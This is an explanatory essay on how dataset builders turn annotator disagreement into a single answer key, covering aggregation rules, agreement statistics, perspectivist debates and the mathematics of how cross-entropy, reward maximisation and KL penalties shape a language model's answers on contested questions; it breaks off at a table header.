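# Contested Questions and the Single Answer Key in AI Training

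## How disagreement is turned into one correct answer

In natural language processing, most machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A research team or company collects texts, pays people called annotators to answer a question about each one, such as whether a post is hateful or a review is positive, and trains a model to reproduce their answers. The finished dataset usually records one answer per text as correct. Researchers call this answer the gold label and use it as the answer key in both training and testing.

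This works well when a correct answer exists and a careful person can find it. But on many contested questions, such as whether a joke is cruel or a tax is fair, informed people disagree for reasons other than carelessness or misreading. A key with one entry per question can't record that disagreement. Some researchers suspect that training on such keys pushes language models towards one-sided answers. Knowing exactly where the disagreement is lost helps in judging whether they are right.

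### One post, five annotators

Dataset builders mostly follow the same steps, which *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes. The builders choose the texts, define what they want to detect, write a labelling scheme with guidelines, have several people label each text, measure how well those people agree, and then merge the labels, typically by majority vote.

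Suppose five annotators judge whether a post is hateful, and three answer yes and two answer no. The dataset records the majority answer, "yes". If one of those three had answered no, it would record "no". A post that all five called hateful also gets a "yes", so the finished dataset doesn't distinguish it from the post that split the annotators.

Splits like this occur in practice. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five judgments on each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, and about 28% of the tweets divided the annotators three to two. One of them, lightly reworded for publication, was "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", which three of the five annotators judged not offensive. To screen out careless work, the team included in each batch of five tweets one on which three expert linguists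 agreed, and discarded a worker's whole batch if the worker got that tweet wrong. The 28% probably overstates how often ordinary tweets divide people, because the team picked two thirds of its tweets from the small minority on which a set of automatic classifiers disagreed.

### Rules for reaching one label

Majority vote is the simplest aggregation rule, and builders have several others.

Averaging suits graded scales. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) converts the labels "no", "maybe" and "yes" for offensive posts into 0, 1 and 2, then summarises the scores by their mean and variance. The variance matters because annotators can agree or disagree and still produce the same mean. If five annotators all choose "maybe", the mean is 1 and the variance is 0. If two choose "no", one "maybe" and two "yes", the mean is still 1 but the variance is 0.8. A dataset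 that keeps only the mean gives both posts the same number.

In adjudication, a senior expert decides the disputed items instead of counting votes. Leonardelli and colleagues accept this for tasks such as marking parts of speech, where annotators mostly differ because the guidelines are unclear, but argue against forcing agreement on what is offensive. One person's judgment can also decide the label in a less visible way. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes what was then best practice. Two or more annotators label a sample, and the builders revise the task and guidelines until agreement on the sample is high enough. A single annotator then labels each item of the real dataset, so most items have no second opinion to record.

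*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) offers a statistical alternative from medicine, a method for estimating how often each observer errs when nobody knows the patient's true state. The method treats each item's true category as a hidden quantity and can start from a rough guess, such as the majority vote. It uses that guess to estimate how often each annotator mistakes one category for another, revises the guess using those error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

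Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which the method overturns a majority. Category 1 covers 20% of all items and category 2 covers 80%. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. Their estimated habits are these:

| Annotator | Label given | Probability of that label if the truth is 1 | Probability of that label if the truth is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
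| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the values in each column by each other and by the category's frequency gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for category 2. The probability of category 1 is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11, although two of the three annotators chose it. This is partly because category 1 is rare. If both categories were equally common, its probability would be about 0.34, so annotator C's choice would still be more probable.

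All of this assumes that each item has one true category. In their survey of the field, *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, not to ambiguous items. If a minority of annotators reserved "hateful" for threats of violence, their estimated error rates would make them look like people who miss hateful posts.

The method can still leave the answer uncertain. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to Dawid and Skene's original data, in which anaesthetists working from a standard form graded the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. Almost no doubt remained for 40 of the patients, but Patient 3 had a 40% probability of being in category 1 and a 60% probability of being in category 2. To produce a single label, someone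 has to choose the most likely category and discard the percentages.

Finally, a builder can delete the items on which people disagree. Leonardelli and colleagues cite earlier work in favour of this, including Jamison and Gurevych's finding that filtering out low-agreement items improved classifiers on four of five tasks. Deletion leaves less trace than any other rule because the remaining items look uncontroversial. If the builder also filters the test set, nobody learns how the model handles the disputed ones.

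### Agreement beyond chance

Before merging labels, builders usually check how well the annotators agree, and the raw percentage can mislead. Two people who label nearly everything "not hateful" will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and C is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Take two annotators and 100 posts:

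| | Second annotator: hateful | Second annotator: not hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator: hateful | 20 | 10 |
| First annotator: not hateful | 10 | 60 |

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts as hateful or not. They agree on 80 posts, so their observed agreement, A, is 0.80. Each calls 30 posts hateful and 70 not, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

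Now suppose hateful posts are rarer. Each annotator calls only 11 posts hateful, and they overlap on just one. They also agree that 79 posts are not hateful, so A is again 0.80. But C rises to 0.11 × 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.804, and kappa drops to about −0.02.

Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high chance-corrected agreement, as measured by statistics such as kappa, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Accurate annotators can score low when one label dominates the data, as often happens in language tasks, and two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Kappa also describes a whole set of items, so a low value doesn't show why annotators disagreed on any one of them.

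### Why annotators differ

Annotators can split three to two for quite different reasons. Xu and Jurgens sort these causes by where they arise (the text, the task or the annotator) and by whether the variation is systematic or random. For contested questions, it is more useful to distinguish between error, ambiguous wording, taste, values and inconclusive evidence.

The simplest cause of disagreement is error, as when a worker in a hurry clicks "not hateful" on a post full of slurs. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four tasks, though some of them may have been torn between answers.

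Even attentive readers have to guess what ambiguous wording means. Leonardelli and colleagues give the example "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" Without the rest of the conversation, an annotator cannot tell whether the writer is threatening a stranger or teasing a friend.

People can disagree about taste without misunderstanding anything. For example, two people can both get a pun, but only one may laugh. The datasets that Frenda and colleagues survey include one on humour and one of Danish book reviews.

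Differing values are harder to demonstrate because they look much like differing interpretations. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlight the words behind their choice. For posts that split annotators between hate speech and offensive, they compared the highlights of pairs who had chosen different labels. In 58% of those pairs, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted identical words. This suggests that people read the posts the same way but had different thresholds for hate speech. It does not establish that values explain those thresholds, since HateXplain has no information on who the annotators were. Frenda and colleagues cite a study that had such information,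 in which judgments of misogyny in Arabic tweets varied with the annotators' religious beliefs. That study had only three annotators, so the effect of belief is difficult to separate from that of personality.

The remaining cause of disagreement is inconclusive evidence. Patient 3 may be an example, since the anaesthetists all worked from the same form, and it may have contained too little information to place the patient in one category. The same thing happens on a larger scale when sound scientific studies reach different conclusions.

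Adding annotators reduces random error, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. When annotators disagree because their values differ, using fifty instead of five gives a better estimate of how a population divides over a post, but it doesn't remove the division. Some researchers want to keep the label distribution, here 60% yes and 40% no, in training and testing, and they call this position perspectivism. Frenda and colleagues distinguish a weak form, which collects and analyses the individual labels, from a strong form, which also trains or tests models on them.

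### Where a single key enters a language model

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of unlabeled text, in which different people answer the same question differently. Answer keys come in after pretraining, at four points.

One way to turn disagreement into a single correct answer is through supervised examples. Developers pair each prompt with an example response and adjust the language model to make those responses more probable. If the only example response to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is a confident yes, that response serves as the answer key.

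Preference labels can also turn disagreement into a single answer. Comparing two responses is quicker than writing a good one, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a separate reward model to give higher scores to the responses that people preferred. The language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Disagreement can be lost when a three-to-two preference is recorded as a single winner, and again when the reward model gives a response one score regardless of who is asking. In *Position*, which proposes a roadmap for AI systems that serve people with differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF fits models to an average preference and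 treats human variation as noise. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that what they found in hate-speech labels carries over to reward models, but they did not test any reward models.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, a prompt might ask for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The language model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the key, 5050. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. This is fine for arithmetic, but if developers gave the same program a multiple-choice moral dilemma with "B" as the key, every response that chose "A" would earn 0, however good its argument.

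Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are the last entry point. Many count how often a model's answers match a key. A benchmark can shape models without directly changing their weights, because developers tend to keep the version that scores best. Sorensen and colleagues call most current benchmarks "monistic", meaning they focus on a single objective.

These entry points do not all constrain a model's answers in the same way. A preference label ranks two whole responses, so if annotators prefer balanced answers, the balanced response becomes the key. Supervised examples can be balanced too, so a single key can include more than one view.

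### Pluralism, concentration and one-sidedness

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI systems that serve people with different values and views. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could be pluralistic. An example question is "Should the city ban private cars from its centre?", asked in a city where 60% of residents would answer yes.

A model has Overton pluralism if it gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On the car ban, such a model gives the case for and the case against. Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. For example,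 a user can ask for an answer from the position of a shopkeeper whose customers drive. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as a reference population would, so that out of 100 requests for a one-word answer, about 60 get a "yes".

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to each kind of pluralism. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance. Steerable pluralism requires somebody to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Under distributional pluralism, a model that matches a population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. They add that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. In the car question, a model that sets out both cases every time never produces the 60–40 split.

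That conflict points to a distinction which complaints about "one-sided AI" often blur. Concentration across samples is a model's giving nearly the same answer each time someone asks. One-sidedness within a response is a single response's presenting one view of a contested question as if it were settled. Either can occur without the other, as three imaginary models show:

| Model | 100 answers to the car question | Concentrated across samples | One-sided within a response |
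| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sets out both cases, in much the same words, every time | Yes | No |
| B | Calls the ban plainly right 60 times and plainly wrong 40 times | No | Yes |
| C | Calls the ban plainly right every time | Yes | Yes |

Model B has perfect distributional pluralism, but a person who asks it once sees only one side of the debate. Every reader gets both sides from Model A, even though it fails the distributional test completely.

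Researchers often measure pluralism by giving a model multiple-choice survey questions and comparing the spread of its answers with a population's. This test can detect whether the model's answers are more concentrated than the population's, but it can't detect one-sidedness within a response, because a one-letter response has no room for a second view. Detecting one-sidedness requires longer answers and a judge who checks which views each answer includes.

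## The arguments for and against a single answer key

Argument can establish what a dataset builder has to assume to record one answer as correct. This is useful because people often defend one kind of answer key with reasons that apply to another kind. Only experiments can establish how training on that answer affects a language model. An unjustified key might barely affect a model trained on millions of opposing opinions, and a justified key might still make a model overconfident about other questions.

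### Why builders want one key

The most familiar argument for a single answer key is that groups make fewer mistakes than individuals. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) want to change current practice but acknowledge that it depends on trust in "collective intelligence".

A shared key also lets teams compare their systems. When two teams test against the same answers, they can attribute a difference in scores to the systems. If each team chose its own answers, a higher score might only mean that its key was more lenient.

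Another argument for a single answer key is that it helps platforms apply their policies fairly. A platform that bans hate speech ought to treat two identical posts alike, whichever moderator sees them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out that social media companies moderate content using long, specific policies (a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's in 2021) and need training data that follow them. A model that reproduced moderators' differing opinions might remove one post and leave an identical one up.

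Defenders of a single key also worry about false balance, presenting a settled question as an open one. Suppose 15 of 100 annotators believe that vaccines cause autism. A model that learns to report the split would be right that people differ, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the evidence is divided. A builder with a single key records "no" and counts the 15 as mistaken.

### What averaging needs

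The first of these reasons has a precise form, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Assume that a yes-or-no question has a right answer, that each annotator has the same chance of finding it, and that they err independently. The chance that the majority is right then depends only on each annotator's accuracy and the number of annotators:

| Chance that each annotator is right | Chance that a majority of 5 is right | Chance that a majority of 25 is right |
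| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Adding annotators helps in the first two rows but hurts in the last, because when most people get a question wrong, a larger group is more likely to get it wrong too. Cabitza and colleagues describe this situation in cases so complex that most annotators may fail and the real experts are a minority.

Independence matters as much as accuracy. On a graded scale, suppose each annotator's score is the true value plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two annotators have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n scores is

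σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the typical error is 10 points and errors are independent, going from 5 annotators to 100 cuts the typical error of the average from about 4.5 points to 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the same increase cuts it only from 6 points to about 4.6, and adding more annotators can't bring it below about 4.5.

People with the same training can easily share an error. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked medical experts and untrained online workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence said only that a physician had identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease it produces. The experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew that to be true, but the untrained workers read more literally and did not. Asking more experts wouldn't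 have corrected the error.

So far the question has had a right answer. Now suppose annotators are asked whether a joke is cruel, and 60% of the population thinks it is. The middle row of the table still applies, but 0.6 is now the share of people who would say yes. The majority says yes 68% of the time with five randomly chosen annotators and 85% of the time with 25. Adding annotators makes the majority answer more predictable, but that is no evidence that the other 40% are mistaken.

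A single round of labels can't show whether a 60–40 split comes from fallible annotators or a divided population. Asking the same people again helps, because people tend to change their careless answers and keep the ones they believe. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, recommend this kind of check to filter out spam without discarding minority opinions. The check can miss sincere errors, since someone who believes that vaccines cause autism will probably give the same answer twice.

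A study that Cabitza and colleagues cite against majority labels could also be used to defend averaging. In it, 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the majority labels represented very few of the experts well, but independent errors would produce much the same figures. If there were two possible diagnoses and each expert were independently right 85% of the time, the majority of 13 would almost always be right, and each expert would agree with it about 85% of the time.

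### One stated rule or many beliefs

The argument from consistent policy doesn't depend on averaging, or even on the question having a true answer. Röttger and colleagues make this clear by distinguishing two ways to label. In prescriptive labelling, the builder writes one belief into the guidelines and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. Neither is better in general, but a builder should choose one because they produce data for different uses.

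To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Group | What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
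| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made the annotators agree. They probably didn't change anyone's mind about what is hateful, though the experiment didn't test for that. Because assignment was random, views in the prescriptive group were presumably as varied as in the descriptive group. High agreement in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the underlying question is uncontested. Annotators in the control group got a short definition and still applied their own views, so a majority vote over their labels would provide neither a consistent rule nor a usable survey. Röttger and colleagues think that most language datasets up to then had the same problem.

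Aroyo and Welty argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality. Their example is a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Under one well-known project's guidelines, annotators had to treat geographic relations as fixed and therefore mark her as located in the capital, even though the sentence can clearly be read to mean that she has left. The objection is good if the aim is to learn what sentences mean to readers. It is weaker against a platform's policy, because there a good label is one that follows the policy.

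Even when labels are meant to enforce a policy, builders have to ask annotators the right question. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to say that someone had broken the rule than that the relevant features were present. A model trained on the factual labels to enforce the rule will therefore be harsher than the annotators would have endorsed.

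The philosopher John Rawls helps explain why one rule can be legitimate when people disagree. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that reasonable people keep disagreeing about morality and religion even when they think carefully and in good faith, because the evidence is complex, they weigh considerations differently, and they have had different experiences. He then asks which shared rules they could accept as fair while continuing to disagree. Similarly, a user can accept a website's decision to remove a joke without agreeing that the joke is cruel.

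This justification applies only when the model is judging whether something breaks the rule. "This post breaks the site's policy" can be correct even if the policy is controversial. If developers use the same labels to teach a general chatbot which jokes are cruel, the chatbot will state one company's decision as a fact about the joke.

### The perspectivist case

Perspectivists want builders to stop treating disagreement among annotators as useless. Aroyo and Welty show how it can carry information about individual sentences. Their annotators all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed a treatment relation between the two. They disagreed about a sentence saying that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. The annotators split because this sentence only implies that antibiotics treat the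 disease.

Aroyo and Welty draw the much larger conclusion from such cases that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their method doesn't need this claim and arguably conflicts with it. They score the experts and the untrained workers for accuracy, and they classify as low quality any worker who persistently disagrees with the crowd and has no like-minded colleagues. Both steps make sense only if some answers are wrong. The uncertainty in the typhus example is about what a sentence expresses, not about whether antibiotics cure typhus.

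The more modest case against a single answer key doesn't depend on relativism. In a longer version of the paper by Cabitza and colleagues, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) propose moving away from gold-standard datasets towards methods that integrate labellers' opinions. Among the reasons given in the shorter version are that disagreement identifies borderline cases, where a user most needs a warning, and that preserving it stops builders from presenting a majority group's opinion as objective advice. The researchers also extend the argument beyond subjective tasks to medicine, citing a study of Parkinson's disease in which experts disagreed on more than half of the cases and group discussion didn't fully resolve their differences.

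The terms "weak" and "strong" perspectivism can mislead, because a weakly perspectivist dataset can contain exactly the same answer key as one made by ordinary majority vote. Cabitza and colleagues call an approach weakly perspectivist even if it reduces the judgments it collects to one label, for example by a weighted vote or after a meeting. The strong form keeps the judgments separate. The simplest way to do this is to copy each item into the training set once per label, so that the post from the earlier example appears three times as hateful and twice as not hateful.

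Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, adds a philosophical difference. She says weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists and suits factual tasks, such as recording the status of a bill, while strong perspectivism assumes several valid answers and suits judgments of tone or toxicity. This distinction helps in choosing a method, but Cabitza and colleagues define the two only by what the builder does with the labels. A builder might reduce the labels to one because a product needs a single output, without believing that any answer is correct.

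The philosopher W. B. Gallie's "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) makes the case for strong perspectivism more precise. Gallie argues that disputes about the proper use of concepts such as art and democracy continue indefinitely, because these concepts express approval and have several parts that people rank differently. "Hateful" seems to fit this description, except that it expresses disapproval. One annotator gives most weight to the writer's intent and another to the harm done to the target, and each can defend the choice. If so, writing a more detailed guideline means choosing one ranking, not discovering which posts are really hateful. Gallie's idea doesn't imply that every answer is equally good, and it doesn't apply to disagreements about typhus.

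When annotators count the people in a photograph, most disagreement is noise. Some critics of the single answer key do not distinguish such tasks from contested questions. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of annotation research published between 2020 and 2025, attribute the whole "ground truth" approach to a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement as noise.

Perspectivists can also partly answer the argument from comparability. Two teams need a shared reference to compare their systems, and a label distribution can serve as one. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hateful, and one system gives it a 58% probability of being hateful while another gives it 95%. Both systems are correct under a single key, but the first scores better when they are compared with the distribution.

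Fleisig and colleagues cite Barbara Plank's 2022 finding that most perspectivist papers still evaluated their models against majority labels. Cabitza and colleagues list incompatibility with standard methods among the drawbacks of their approach, but Sirotkina says that replacing one correct label with a distribution during training takes a single line of code. Recruiting enough annotators is harder. If three of five annotators answer yes, that result is statistically compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the population answering yes. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and mention a study that recruited 641 annotators to label only 15 examples.

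### Sincerity, truth and working conditions

The harshest criticism of perspectivism comes from Mathieu Valette, of the Inalco language institute in Paris, in an essay in the *Proceedings of NLPerspectives* (2024). Valette argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth, and that a label, as an honest report of an annotator's reaction, is evidence more about the annotator than about the text. He links the idea that there are many equal truths to post-truth politics and pseudoscience, although he concedes that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths.

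Aroyo and Welty's slogan invites this charge. Cabitza and colleagues are less exposed to it, since they acknowledge that some divergent labels come from inattention or negligence and call for research on separating these from real differences of view. A perspectivist can also reply that people's considered reactions are a large part of what there is to know on a question like whether a joke is cruel. But Valette is right that this reply fails on whether vaccines cause autism, because a builder learns nothing about vaccines by counting sincere beliefs.

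Valette also argues that if sincere reactions are the object of study, an annotator's mood, fatigue and hunger could matter as much as age or nationality, and dataset builders don't record them. Fleisig and colleagues raise a related problem from a more sympathetic position. Perspectivist studies often treat demographic groups as the source of disagreement, but one study they cite found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict hate-speech labels well. In another, people's social media use and their opinions on whether toxic content is a problem greatly helped prediction. A dataset that represents every age group and gender could therefore still miss the differences that predict how people label content.

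Valette's main ethical complaint is that perspectivists leave the annotators' work unchanged. Annotators still do tedious, poorly paid piecework, some of it on hateful material, whether or not anyone preserves their opinions. He would replace much of this with skilled analysis of carefully chosen texts, such as studying everything a habitual abuser has posted instead of labelling isolated tweets. This is a fair criticism of the industry, but it is no reason to prefer a single key, because majority-vote datasets depend on the same labour.

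### Who decides which answers are reasonable

Nobody in this debate wants to keep every answer. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They observe that perspectivists often leave such limits unstated. This does little harm when the subject is a bird, but with hate speech or misinformation, whoever sets the limit decides which minority answers count as perspectives and which as errors. If the builder hasn't written the limit down, nobody can challenge it.

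A builder can decide which answers count as reasonable by popular support or by evidence, but neither test is enough alone. Accepting any answer that enough people hold would let in popular falsehoods, while evidence does little to settle questions about cruelty or fair taxation, where people can agree on all the facts and still differ. Sorensen and colleagues, whose Overton pluralism depends on such a limit, accept an answer on either ground, so a false belief held by a significant part of the population could qualify as reasonable. To avoid this, a builder could first separate factual claims from value claims, then judge the former by evidence and the latter by breadth of support. Many questions contain both kinds of claim. For example, whether a city should ban cars depends partly on what a ban would do to air quality and partly on how much clean air is worth to people who need to drive.

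The choice of annotators raises the same difficulty. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labelling, in which everyone counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling. Medical questions belong near the expert end and community norms near the democratic one. Fleisig and colleagues also count lived experience as expertise, so someone from the group a post insults may understand it better than the majority does. That person's labels can be far from the average, and so biased in the statistical sense, without the person being prejudiced. Lived experience plausibly helps people recognise a slur, but it is less clear that it should give them extra weight in deciding what a platform ought to ban.

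Even if each user has a personalised model, someone still has to decide when personalisation is appropriate, because Fleisig and colleagues warn that such a model could support misinformation its user already believes.

### When one key is defensible

A single answer key is defensible as a record of fact when the question has an answer, annotators are more likely than not to find it, and they don't share a source of error. A settled scientific question has an answer even if much of the public disagrees with it. If most people would get the question wrong, the builder of the key needs experts or direct evidence instead of a vote.

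A single answer key is also defensible as a rule, even for a contested question. The builder should then publish the rule, train annotators to apply it, and use the resulting model only for decisions under that rule. People who reject the rule can then see what they are objecting to.

When careful people disagree over values, or the evidence is inconclusive, a builder can't defensibly record the majority's answer as simply correct. A large majority doesn't change this when the disagreement is over values, and neither does a high kappa obtained by telling annotators what to choose. If the format allows only one entry, the builder can record "disputed" or, for a chatbot, write an example response that explains both positions.

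## What the mathematics says a model learns from one key

Suppose 60% of annotators answer A to a contested question and 40% answer B. Developers can train a model to predict those judgments, or use them to reward the model's answers. If the developers keep every judgment, a model trained to predict them can learn the 60–40 split, but a model trained only to maximise reward still moves towards answering A every time.

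### Predicting the labels

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to the labels in the data. Language models minimise it too, both in pretraining and when they learn from supervised examples. If p is the model's probability for A, and q is the share of training labels that are A, the average penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

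The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The penalty is therefore lowest where p equals q. If the developers keep every label, q is 0.6, so the penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Raising p to 0.99 would increase the penalty from 0.67 to 1.85, because the model would give only a 1% probability to the answer on 40% of the labels.

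A majority key changes q to 1, so the penalty becomes −ln p, which keeps shrinking until p reaches 1. Training stops before p gets there, but no label in the data moves the model back towards B.

This calculation assumes that the model can tell the question apart from others. Suppose instead that it treats alike thousands of posts that each divide the population 60–40 in favor of A. The model then learns how often the majority vote comes out as A. As in the jury calculation, this is 68% of the time with five annotators per post and 85% with 25. A noisy majority vote can therefore preserve some of the disagreement by accident, but less of it as the vote becomes more reliable.

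### Rewarding the answers

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned more than its average. Suppose a developer tries to preserve disagreement by drawing an annotator at random each time and paying a reward of 1 if that annotator agrees with the model. Answering A earns 0.6 on average and answering B earns 0.4. A model that answers A with probability p therefore expects to earn

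0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Expected reward is highest when p is 1, meaning that the model always answers A. That model would earn 0.6, while one that copied the population and answered A 60% of the time would earn 0.52. Cross-entropy severely penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that 40% of people choose, but expected reward has no such penalty. With a majority key, A earns 1 and the other answer earns 0, so the expected reward is p. The best policy is the same, but the incentive to adopt it is five times as strong.

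Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how a model gets there. "Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates its probability on a few of the outputs it could give. They study a simplified learner that has one adjustable score per outcome, converts the scores into probabilities, and follows the exact slope of the expected reward in tiny steps. Rewards can be noisy as long as each outcome's average stays fixed, which covers the randomly drawn annotator. The logarithm of the odds of A over B then changes at the rate

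p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

where a is the amount by which an outcome's average reward exceeds what the model currently earns. In the 60–40 example this comes to 0.4p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. A takes over even if it starts out rare.

This equation does not support some of the paper's broader claims. Sinha and colleagues describe the odds as growing exponentially, but in the example the rate falls towards zero as p approaches 1, and the odds eventually grow roughly in proportion to training time. They also say that collapse is unavoidable when rewards are equal. But if A and B received the same reward and the model had no other option, both rewards would equal the average, and under the equation p would not change.

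Adding a worse third option does produce the effect they describe, because both good outcomes then beat the average and the one that is already more common gets the larger boost. Their small grid experiment illustrates the advantage of being common. Two destinations carried the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other, and a standard algorithm ended up choosing the first almost every time. An opinion that a model can express in many ways might have a similar advantage, although the grid experiment doesn't test that.

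Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. The model's probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards, so average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a 60–40 split. The remedy can't restore information lost when the key records only the majority answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model still always chooses A. The split also depends on where the developer sets the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 1 to both average rewards leaves their difference unchanged but turns the 60–40 split into 53–47.

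### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference to increase reward. Because the penalty changes the objective, the result about expected reward alone is no longer enough to determine where training ends.

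With two answers, the best p is easiest to find through the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising p increases the expected reward at a rate of r(A) − r(B), the gap between the two rewards. It increases the penalty at a rate of β times the difference between the model's log odds and the reference model's. The two rates balance when

log odds of A = reference log odds of A + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

For any number of responses, the same reasoning makes the best probability of each one proportional to

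reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model is evenly split and β is 0.1. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 give log odds of 2, so the trained model answers A about 88% of the time. Majority-key rewards of 1 and 0 give log odds of 10, so it answers A over 99.99% of the time. Keeping every label helps once there is a penalty, but it doesn't recover the 60–40 split. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, that would take a β of about 0.49.

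*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives every option some probability, provided the reference model does, and presents the result as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee does little to preserve the minority view here, because the probability of B under the majority key is about 1 in 22,000.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

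In RLHF, the rewards come from a reward model. The usual way to turn people's choices between responses into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The reward model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. Training minimises cross-entropy on the recorded winners, so if A wins 60% of the comparisons, the model learns the gap that predicts 60%, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If a majority key records A as the winner every time, no finite gap minimises the loss, and the gap keeps growing until something else stops the training. The size of the gaps in real reward models has to be measured.

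The table shows how often the trained model would answer A, again starting from an evenly split reference model:

| Source of the rewards | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
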